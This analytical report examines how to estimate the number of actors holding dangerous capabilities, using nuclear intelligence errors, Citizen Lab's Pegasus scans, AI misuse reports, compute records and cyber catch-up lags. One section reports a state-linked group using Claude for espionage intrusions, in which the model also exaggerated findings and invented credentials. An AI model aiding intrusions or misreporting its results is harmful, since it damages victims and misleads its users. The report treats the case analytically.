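The political scientist Alexander Montgomery judged US assessments more harshly, after comparing them with what later became known about 16 of the roughly 25 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons. He published the study with Adam Mount in 2014 as *Misestimation*, and an early version, *Misunderestimation*, dates from 2006. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery had found by 2010 that the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. That leaves at most seven that it had underestimated or judged correctly.

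The two studies disagree partly because they score different things. Miller scores individual judgements about intentions, including many correct judgements that a country would not seek the bomb. Montgomery and Mount score whole programmes, and only in countries suspected of having had one, so the countries that analysts rightly dismissed don't raise the measured accuracy. Neither study can include undiscovered programmes, so both probably undercount misses.

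Montgomery mainly blames existing policy for distorting the analysis. In the 1990s, when Washington was negotiating with North Korea, US agencies expected it to make a few bombs from reactor plutonium. After relations worsened in the early 2000s, they warned of a second programme, to enrich uranium in centrifuges. Koch reports that Montgomery doubted these warnings in 2010. That November, however, North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a plant that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings may still have been premature or exaggerated, but the case is a weaker example of an overestimate than it seemed a few months earlier, which shows that even a retrospective count of errors depends on the evidence available so far.

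Analysts also had a reason to overestimate. A history published by the CIA describes how they leaned towards the most plausible worst case when judging Soviet forces, because an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only mean more defence than necessary. This is sensible when setting defence budgets, but it does harm if the worst case then circulates as the best estimate. However, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds that the three countries' agencies did not routinely inflate the risk from India and Argentina, except when they expected an arms race.

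Estimates from the same period erred in both directions. In this table the Soviet estimate comes from War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and the others come from the documents that Burr and the National Security Archive published:

| Country | US estimate | What became known later |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | First bomb most probably in 1953 | First test in 1949 |
| France | A possible future nuclear power (1957) | It had already taken the basic decisions |
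| Japan | Even chance of a bomb (1957) | It never built one |
| India | Better than even chance of a decision to build weapons within a few years (1964) | First explosion in 1974, decision on an arsenal in 1989 |
| Israel | Leaders had probably not yet decided (1964) | Basic decisions in 1962, two weapons by June 1967 |

The estimate for Israel is the most instructive because it got worse with time. In 1963 the analysts expected Israel to try to build a weapon within several years unless outside pressure stopped it. A year later they thought its leaders were undecided, and they named the lack of a plant for separating plutonium as an important obstacle. Historians have since established that Israel was building one underground at its Dimona reactor site. The plant was a good indicator, since a plutonium bomb requires one, but the analysts assumed that because they had not seen one, Israel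 did not have one.

### Iraq before 1991 and before 2003

Assessments of Iraq's nuclear programme contained both kinds of error within 12 years. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites Iraq had declared and reported nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq ran a large enrichment programme elsewhere. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than 20.

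In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied heavily on its attempts to buy aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools that would suit a centrifuge plant. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it.

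Iraq showed much the same indicators before 1991 and in 2002: imports with civilian and military uses, experienced scientists, and a government that deceived inspectors. Clean inspections reassured people before 1991, but by 2002 analysts knew that Iraq had once hidden an entire programme from inspectors, and they took the lack of evidence as a sign of better hiding.

Analysts had updated their estimates of Iraq's weapons programme in the wrong direction, given that inspectors had become more likely to detect one. Before 1991 the inspectors saw mostly what Iraq chose to declare. Afterwards, with far wider powers, they found and destroyed much of the programme. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* cites the judgement that US intelligence was unable or unwilling to grasp that the inspections had succeeded. It also gives a reason for Iraq to be evasive even without weapons, which was to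 deter Iran by keeping it guessing. Actors can therefore feign a capability as well as hide one, and an analyst who treats evasiveness as proof of a capability will count some bluffers.

### Grouping spyware servers into operators

The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, spyware that takes over mobile phones. Its customer list is secret. Citizen Lab's *HIDE AND SEEK* (2018) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto estimated the number of customers without access to the list.

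Phones infected with Pegasus have to contact servers on the internet, and those servers behaved in recognisable ways. Between August 2016 and August 2018 the researchers scanned the internet for servers that set up encrypted connections in one particular way and also showed one of two patterns in how they passed traffic on. The scans found 1,091 internet addresses and 1,014 domain names. Each customer used many servers, so the researchers grouped most of the matches with a technique that they named Athena and did not publish. This produced 36 clusters, about a thirtieth of the number of addresses, and the researchers believe that each cluster was a separate operator.

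Citizen Lab then looked for infected phones. When a phone looks up a domain name, its internet provider stores the answer for a few minutes. The researchers queried about 38,000 machines that pass on such look-ups, to see whether somebody on the same network had recently asked for a Pegasus domain. To avoid false alarms, they required at least four valid answers for each domain on a provider's network, and hits on both of the domains that an operator seemed to use for controlling phones. In a 24-hour trial with 50 unrelated domains, their rules for filtering the answers removed every false alarm. Citizen Lab acknowledges that, because it was so strict, the method may have missed many infections. It also did no probing in mainland China.

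Citizen Lab listed 45 countries with suspected infections from NSO's spyware. NSO replied that the list was inaccurate because it does not sell in many of those countries. Citizen Lab answered that a country with an infected phone is not necessarily a customer. For example, one operator, apparently focused on Saudi Arabia, had suspected infections in 12 countries, including Canada, France and Britain. A phone can also appear to be in the wrong country if its traffic passes through another one. Vice reported that Lookout, a mobile security company tracking NSO separately, had detected more than 100 infections but could not confirm all the countries. Comparing the two sets of operators name by name could have supported an overlapping-list estimate.

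### NSO's own figures

NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* of June 2021, and 56 customers in 31 countries in December 2023. Dividing the 36 clusters by the 60 customers gives 60%. This is only a rough guide to the detection rate, but it is about as close as anyone has come to measuring one for a hidden group of this kind.

The dates differ by almost three years. The 36 clusters are a total over two years, and three of them had shut down by July 2017. The scan had therefore found 33 active operators, which would be 55% of NSO's customers if it already had 60 in the summer of 2018, or 73% if it had 45 then and grew later.

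The units also differ, since Citizen Lab counts clusters and NSO counts customers. Citizen Lab notes that some clusters may be demonstration or test systems. One cluster focused on Mexico may be a continuation of another that closed after an earlier exposure, so the same customer could appear twice. A single government can include several customers, such as a police force and an intelligence service. Comparing countries instead would give 45 with victims against 40 with buyers, an impossible detection rate of 113%, because victims and buyers can be in different countries. NSO's figures are also unaudited.

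*HIDE AND SEEK* reports suspected infections for 33 of the 36 operators in its summary, but lists them for only 27 in its tables. Thirty-three is the number of operators still active in 2018, so the summary may give that figure by mistake. Such slips are easy to make when one study counts servers, operators, infections and countries, and the best way to prevent them is to define each number where it appears.

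The scan worked as well as it did because Pegasus needs servers that infected phones can reach. Private copies of an open-weight AI model need no such servers, so a 60% detection rate for the people who run them is more likely to be a maximum than a typical value.

### What AI companies count as misuse

AI companies have a much better view of their own customers. A company that runs a model as a service can see what users type, what the model answers, when they are active and often how they pay. Investigators can connect several accounts to one group and sometimes to a known government unit. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish some of what they find, but their counts have little in common:

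| Company and date | Number reported | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | More than 40 since February 2024 | Networks that broke its rules, including scammers and propagandists |
| Google, January 2025 | More than 20 countries | Countries whose government-backed groups used its Gemini model |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One | A group, GTG-1002, that used its Claude model for espionage |

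Adding these counts together would not give a meaningful total, because one group may use all three services, one country may have a dozen groups, and a network that writes fake comments has little in common with one that breaks into computers.

Most of this misuse also falls far short of a dangerous capability. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* describes government hackers who used Gemini to research organisations, translate text and debug code. It concludes that they worked more productively but had not developed novel capabilities. A hacking group that uses a chatbot only to translate its emails is misusing AI and may be dangerous for other reasons, but it does not have the ability to break into a corporate network with AI, because the model plays no part in the break-in.

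Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 hacking campaign in mid-September 2025 and judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the group had to check its results.

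Whether GTG-1002 counts as a holder depends on the stated level of capability. It could run largely automated intrusions with experienced people in charge, but Anthropic's report does not establish that it could have done so without them, or that a less skilled group could have done the same with the same access. Outside researchers also complained that Anthropic released too little technical evidence for others to check its claims. The group lost that way of using the model when Anthropic banned its accounts. If it then moved to a downloaded model, it became invisible to those counting, but the number of holders may not have changed.

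These reports miss almost all use of downloaded models, because providers cannot see copies on private machines. Tests of open-weight models can show what someone with a copy could do, but not how many people have one. The exceptions come to light through victims. In November 2025 Google described malware, used by a Russian military intelligence group against Ukraine, that queried Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ukrainian investigators had captured the malware, which sent its requests to a public hosting service. If the group had run the model on its own machines, investigators could not have found those requests.

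### More detections and more searching

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft named five state-linked groups from four countries. By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, and by October 2025 its total was more than 40 networks. This total is cumulative, so it can only rise. If operations and networks are comparable units, the last two figures suggest a fairly steady pace of about 20 a year.

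Even a rise in the yearly number would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 groups misuse a service in each of two years. In the first year, the company's investigators find 20 of them. The company then hires more staff and improves its software, and in the second year they find 40. The published number doubles, although the number of misusers hasn't changed. It would also have doubled if the investigators had still found only 20% of misusers but the number of misusers had risen to 200.

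To separate a rise in misuse from better detection, a company would have to publish how many investigators it employed, what share of its traffic they screened, and which rules they changed. It could also run the current year's detection software over an old sample of traffic. If the new software finds twice as many cases in that sample as the original search did, better detection explains a doubling in reported cases. None of this would help explain a fall in the numbers, which might mean that misusers had given up or switched to models nobody monitors.

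### How much silence is worth

All these methods become less reliable when the actors learn how the methods work. In August 2016 the Citizen Lab researchers knew of 237 Pegasus servers. NSO apparently took down nearly all of them at least two days before Citizen Lab published its findings. When a few servers reappeared in the following weeks, they no longer matched the researchers' fingerprint, which relied on harmless-looking decoy pages that the servers showed to unexpected visitors. NSO had removed those pages. Two competing spyware companies had made similar changes after Citizen Lab described how it found their servers.

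Scans using the old fingerprint that autumn would have found almost no trace of Pegasus. With a new fingerprint, the researchers found about seven operators one month after publication and 14 after two months. They were able to keep tracking the company partly because one operator had mistakenly reused some old equipment. Their later count of 36 therefore depended partly on luck, and it probably overrepresents careless operators.

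How far silence should lower an estimate depends on the detection probability $p$. Let $q$ be the probability, before a search, that an organisation holds the capability. If false alarms are negligible and the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + (1-q)}.$$

If the initial probability that an actor holds the capability is 50% ($q = 0.5$), the effect of seeing no sign of it depends on $p$, the probability that an actor with the capability would show one. For a company that publishes its results and advertises its products, $p$ might be 0.9, and seeing no sign lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. For an intelligence service that knows what analysts look for, $p$ might be 0.1, and seeing no sign lowers the probability only to 47%.

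Repeating the search does not necessarily help. Ten independent searches with $p = 0.1$ would lower the probability to 26%. But an actor that has learned to avoid an indicator avoids it every time, so if all ten searches look for the same purchases or server behaviour, the last nine add almost nothing and the probability stays near 47%.

In 1969, British intelligence had seen no preparations for an Indian nuclear test and promised policymakers six months' warning of an atmospheric one. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, it added that India could arrange a simple demonstration at short notice and probably conceal the preparations for some time. India carried out its first explosion in 1974, and British intelligence gave no warning. The caveat was correct, but a policymaker who remembered only the promise would have been reassured by five years without a warning.

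Detection rates learned from known cases make the problem worse, because the known cases are mostly the careless ones. Suppose there are ten careless holders and ten careful ones, and a search finds 90% of the careless and 10% of the careful. On average it finds nine careless holders and one careful one. An analyst who measured the detection rate on careless actors would divide those ten by 0.9 and estimate 11 holders, nine too few. On average, nine of the ten holders the search misses are careful, and they are likely to include the military programmes and professional criminals that defenders worry about most.

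Silence can occasionally suggest that an actor has a capability. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. His inference was sound because the field had been active and publication had stopped suddenly. A developer that stops publishing its cyber scores gives the same kind of signal, but an organisation that never published anything does not, and an analyst can only widen the interval to allow for it.

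## Records of models and computing power

Somebody has to train a model before anyone else can copy, rent or steal it. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, so the developers, $D$, are the easiest holders to count. The usual measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and Epoch AI has tried to list every model above it.

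### Epoch AI's list of large models

Epoch AI's list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models. Its researchers reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers. They also searched leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored about as well as models known to be near or above the threshold, and checked the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Versions built on the same training run count as one model.

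The 33 models come from only 12 developers:

| Developer | Models | Largest estimate ($10^{25}$ FLOP) | Best confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 | low-precision |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 | low-precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15 | low-precision |
| xAI | 2 | 46 | high-precision |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 | high-precision |
| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 | high-precision |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 | low-precision |
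| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 | high-precision |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 | high-precision |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 | high-precision |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 | high-precision |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 | low-precision |

Nine of the 33 estimates are "high-precision", mostly because the developer disclosed the sizes of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Another 14 estimates are "low-precision", and the remaining ten are "speculative". OpenAI's o3, for example, is on the list because it probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had the hardware for a run of that size.

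The records are least precise for the three developers with the most models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of their 19 models has a high-precision estimate. The number of developers is still more reliable than the number of models. Removing all ten speculative models leaves 23 models, but these still come from 12 developers, because a developer counts if even one of its models qualifies, and OpenAI, for example, has eight. The doubtful cases are developers like Aramco, whose only model has a low-precision estimate just above the threshold.

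In November 2026 the list still ended in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes the list's successor, a live database that labels models above $10^{23}$ FLOP "large-scale" and those in the top ten by training compute at their release "frontier". Neither label matches the old threshold, so a current count requires filtering the data and judging the doubtful cases again.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

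The compute estimates for about seven of the 33 models come mainly from benchmark scores. Epoch AI used models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then used these curves to convert a new model's scores into compute values and took the median as the estimate.

The curve flattens near the top, which makes high scores hard to interpret. On a simple S-curve from 0% to 100%, going from 95% to 96% changes the compute estimate (on a log scale) almost six times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Developers also get better scores from the same compute every year, so an old curve overestimates the compute of new models. For this reason, Epoch AI fitted the curve only to relatively efficient models and did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as o1, which do extra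 computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven reported tests involved models below $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the method put two of them above it, which would raise the count of models above that threshold from two to four. One of the two was a Llama 3 model trained with $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which the method estimated at $2.0 \times 10^{25}$. The method made no errors in the other direction, but only two tests involved models above the threshold.

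If errors of that size follow a bell curve on the log scale and the scores are the only evidence, a model estimated at $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, such as Claude 3 Opus, has roughly a 30% chance of actually being below the threshold. For GPT-4o, estimated at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, the chance is under 10%.

### Twenty-two models that might qualify

Epoch AI identified 22 more models that it thinks are below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Suppose each has a 30% chance of qualifying. The expected number is then $22 \times 0.3 = 6.6$, for a total of about 40, if all the listed models are correct. The uncertainty depends on whether the errors are related. If they are independent, the standard deviation is

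$$\sqrt{22 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 2.1,$$

and the total is probably between 35 and 44. If all 22 estimates share one error, either all the models qualify or none do. The standard deviation is then $22 \times \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 10$, and the total is 33 with a probability of 70% and 55 with a probability of 30%. The truth is presumably in between. Each developer has its own secrets, but an outdated curve would push all the score-based estimates in the same direction.

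### What a wider search missed

Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe an earlier search in more detail in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. Using a threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP, they found 81 models and another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed details. When they typed translated terms such as "large AI model" into the Chinese search engine Baidu, they found many more models that their earlier sources had all missed. Searches of the academic literature had turned up no new models, which would suggest, by the logic of repeated searches, that few were missing.

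Since then, Epoch AI has run automated searches in 15 languages besides English, covering five a month, with the aim of finding any model within three months of its release. The searches can only find models that somebody has announced, and Rahman and colleagues say they don't know how many models developers have kept secret. They also note that counting products can overstate the number of developers, since a company that sells a chatbot may be using OpenAI's model without having trained one itself. They did not try to determine how many organisations could build a large model, which is closer to the number defenders want.

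### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028 (a 90% interval), with a median of 165. There were about 30 in April 2025, so the median implies growth of almost 60% a year. They expect 45 to 148 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, up from two.

Their method starts from the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute, or $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If those models averaged $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, there would have been about six of them.

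Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the size of the largest single training run by multiplying the money invested in chips by the computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It assumes that the result keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, then draws a growing number of models from the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest. This gives 10 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the more cautious scenario and 528 in the more aggressive one.

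The two forecasts broadly agree, although Epoch AI's seems to reach 80 models about a year before Kumar and Manning's. The agreement is weak evidence because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. In a test on past data, Epoch AI used figures up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and missed by five models on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it missed by an average of 8.5 models.

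The forecasts are harder to compare with what has happened since. The mid-2025 list includes two models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI projected ten such models by 2026, but there appears to be no later public count using the same definition, so neither forecast has been properly tested.

Both forecasts also depend on records that arrive late. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, which could be a real decline or a reporting delay. A copy of the database from a year earlier showed the fall starting earlier, which would fit a delay in recording recent models. Kumar and Manning left out the 2024 data for this reason.

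Records become less complete as the largest models move further above a compute threshold. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above $10^{23}$ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable models with compute estimates. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, by early 2027 it will be a thousand times greater than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Many models near $10^{25}$ FLOP may then go unrecorded, so the recorded count could flatten while the true number keeps rising.

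More models need not mean more developers, either. If the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list each trained three more qualifying models a year for three and a half years, the total would reach 159, close to Kumar and Manning's median. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as useful future work.

### How GPT-3 spread

The spread of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, shows how much the number of developers can differ from the number of holders. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces this spread up to late 2022. DeepMind had a better model after seven months. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself came after 23 months, when Meta published OPT-175B. In between, other developers built nine similar models but did not make the parameters of any of them widely available.

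Money was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million for GPT-3 but only $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because chips had improved. Money and expertise could partly substitute for each other. According to Rethink Priorities, only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3 with a total computing budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a team could have afforded more failed attempts, and four people with a combined two years of full-time experience with large language models would have been enough.

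DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but they seem to have lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up the work of others. A record of computing power would have shown in advance that both companies were able to build such a model, but not whether they would build one.

Papers on the models also came out late. OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by an estimated four months, and DeepMind delayed the paper on its own model by nine, partly because neither wanted wide access to a powerful model too soon. A count of published models in the spring of 2021 would have missed DeepMind's.

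Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that, after two years, every publicly known model of this kind had come from a company with more than $10 million that specialised in machine learning, or from a partnership with one. But once OPT-175B and BLOOM, a similar model, were available, hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run one independently. Running BLOOM for a day cost about $240. In the terms used earlier, $D$ was around ten and $C$ could have been a hundred times larger.

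### Chips, data centres and smuggling

Hardware records can set an upper limit on the number of training runs. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest run of a year uses half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it uses 5%, up to 20 could.

The ceiling is useful only close to the frontier. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of that speed for 100 days, it performs $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 2,900 chips. The number could be from 1,000 to 6,000, depending on numerical precision and how well the team uses the hardware. Epoch AI cites a report of a cluster with 400,000 newer chips under construction in 2025. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could complete about 137 such runs in 100 days. Knowing that the cluster exists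 therefore barely narrows the estimate of how many developers have crossed the threshold.

The known developers use only some of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Some of the rest belongs to cloud companies that rent chips to customers. Records of sales and buildings list the owner of the chips but not the customer who trains a model on them.

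When chips are smuggled, sales records no longer show who uses them. An estimate of smuggled chips can show roughly how much computing power has reached a country, but not how many developers share it. Because 2,900 H100s are enough to train one model, 29,000 smuggled H100s could allow ten developers to train one model each, or one developer to train ten. An estimate that is uncertain by tens of thousands of chips could therefore miss several developers.

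### The European register

A legal duty to report, such as the EU's, would be a better source. The AI Act, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. The Commission could therefore learn about a model before its training run ends, earlier than through any other indicator discussed here.

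The public has benefited little from these records so far. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission says its AI Office has been receiving information from developers since August 2025, but the office does not appear to have published a list. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, but does not name the developers that were asked about safety.

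Another duty gives a rare indication of how complete such records are. Developers of general-purpose models, including many far below $10^{25}$ FLOP, have to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL, in its independent count *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found summaries for 39 models and judged that 20 more should have had one. By that count, about two-thirds of the models complied. But three weeks later the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies without summaries, according to Mondaq. Each company presumably has at least one model, so AIAL may have missed some.

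The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act has 29 signatories, but Meta is not among them, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter item about the code, so the list of signatories cannot replace a register. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not apply its rules, which include the notification duty, to a model available only in, say, China. Even a complete European list would therefore give only a confirmed minimum for the worldwide count.

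### The access effect

Toner's point that more and more actors can afford to reproduce an existing capability is what Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the *access effect*. They split the falling cost behind it into two steps. Money buys computing power at a rate that improves as chips get better, and computing power produces performance at a rate that improves as training methods get better. If $i$ is the investment, $f_h$ the first conversion and $f_a$ the second, performance is

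$$p = f_a\bigl(f_h(i)\bigr).$$

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these two trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which roughly explains the fall.

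The same improvements also let the richest developers build better models than before, which Pilz and colleagues call the *performance effect*. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new dangerous capabilities first.

How fast other actors follow depends on how many of them have slightly smaller budgets. Suppose the number able to spend at least $C$ is proportional to $C^{-a}$. If the cost falls by a factor $f$ in a year, the number who can afford it becomes

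$$N' = N \times \frac{(C/f)^{-a}}{C^{-a}} = N f^{a}.$$

If $a = 0.5$, ten times as many actors can afford a capability when its cost falls to a hundredth. Nobody has a reliable value for $a$, but Epoch AI's list allows a rough estimate. Twelve developers had trained a model with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, five had reached $5 \times 10^{25}$ and two had reached $10^{26}$. The drop from twelve to five implies $a \approx 0.54$, and the drop from twelve to two implies $a \approx 0.78$. These figures reflect what developers chose to spend rather than the most they could have spent. The list also probably misses more developers at the lower compute levels, which would make the true $a$ larger.

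The value of $f$ is even less certain. Epoch AI puts existing estimates of the improvement in training methods at 1.8 to 5.3 a year, but published estimates also include 6 and a range from 16 to 60. Starting from five actors, the number a year later would be:

| Yearly fall in cost | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 | 12 |
| 6-fold | 12 | 21 |
| 16-fold | 20 | 46 |
| 60-fold | 39 | 132 |

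The figures in the table are closer to a ceiling on the number of new developers, because the calculation wrongly assumes that everyone gets the improvements at once and that money is the only barrier. Large developers keep some of their methods to themselves, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, and the GPT-3 case shows how much expertise matters. The figures do not include actors that download a finished model and pay nothing for training.

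### Why compute is a weakening proxy

A count of models above a compute threshold can include models that lack the dangerous capability. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video and are irrelevant to hacking. If Anthropic was right in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, none of the 33 could, because all are older. Counting the developers on the list would then have given 12 with that capability, when the correct number was zero.

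Later the error goes the other way, because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 5.3-fold a year, a developer can match GPT-4 with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP after about five months. If it falls 1.8-fold a year, this takes 15 months. Improvements can also come suddenly. In 2022 DeepMind published a better way to balance model size against the amount of training data, and Rethink Priorities estimates that this alone cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds.

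An analyst could lower the threshold each year to keep tracking the same capability. With a 3-fold yearly improvement, the threshold for GPT-4's level would fall from $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ to about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in three years. But in that range, Epoch AI's notable models with compute estimates made up only about a quarter of the known total, so the correction moves the threshold to where the records are least complete.

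*Distillation* further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability for far less compute. Any record of the compute that produced that ability is under the name of the large model's developer. Reasoning models cause a similar problem because they do extra computation for each answer, so two models with the same training compute may differ widely in what they can do.

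Epoch AI notes that leading developers have also tended to publish fewer training details in recent years. It had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. Without those details, analysts have to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. If they then use that estimate as evidence of the model's capability, the scores are the only real evidence, and it would be better to use them directly.

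Theft does not appear in any of these records. An intelligence service that steals a model's parameters, or a company that downloads an open-weight model, needs enough chips to run the model but does not need to train it. If an actor stole a model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the number of holders at the highest level of capability would rise by one, but the recorded compute, the number of models and the number of developers would not change.

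## Capability tests: how long other developers take to catch up

Computing power is at best a stand-in for what a model can do, whereas a test measures the capability more directly. If a new model scores about as well as a rival's older one, an analyst can date the spread of that level of capability. The rival had it by the older release date and the newcomer by the newer one. The time between them is the *catch-up lag*. For a level of capability $c$,

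$$L(c) = T_F(c) - T_L(c),$$

where $T_L(c)$ is the release date of the first model in the leading group to reach $c$, and $T_F(c)$ is the release date of the first model in the following group to do so. The leaders are usually closed models and the followers open-weight ones.

If closed models first reached some level in April and the lag is usually six months, a downloadable model at that level should appear around October. But measurements of the lag published in 2026 range from four to ten months, a large difference for a defender deciding when repairs must be finished.

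### UK AISI's study of July 2026

UK AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws or breaking codes. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of it, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model attempted every task five times.

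At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (both February 2026), a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test was a simulated network attack, mainly The Last Ones, which most models attempted ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. This puts V4-Pro at least seven months behind on this test, so the study's headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

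UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and it concludes that the gap has narrowed. The followers were also cheaper to run. On tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

UK AISI gives several reasons for caution. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations, and a stalled attack does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. The 70 tasks are a subset of 96, chosen to allow comparison with older models, although the full set with a larger computing allowance gave the same matches. The results cover only cyber capabilities. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large jumps in April 2026, and UK AISI says its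 result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps.

### How Epoch's index joins benchmarks into one scale

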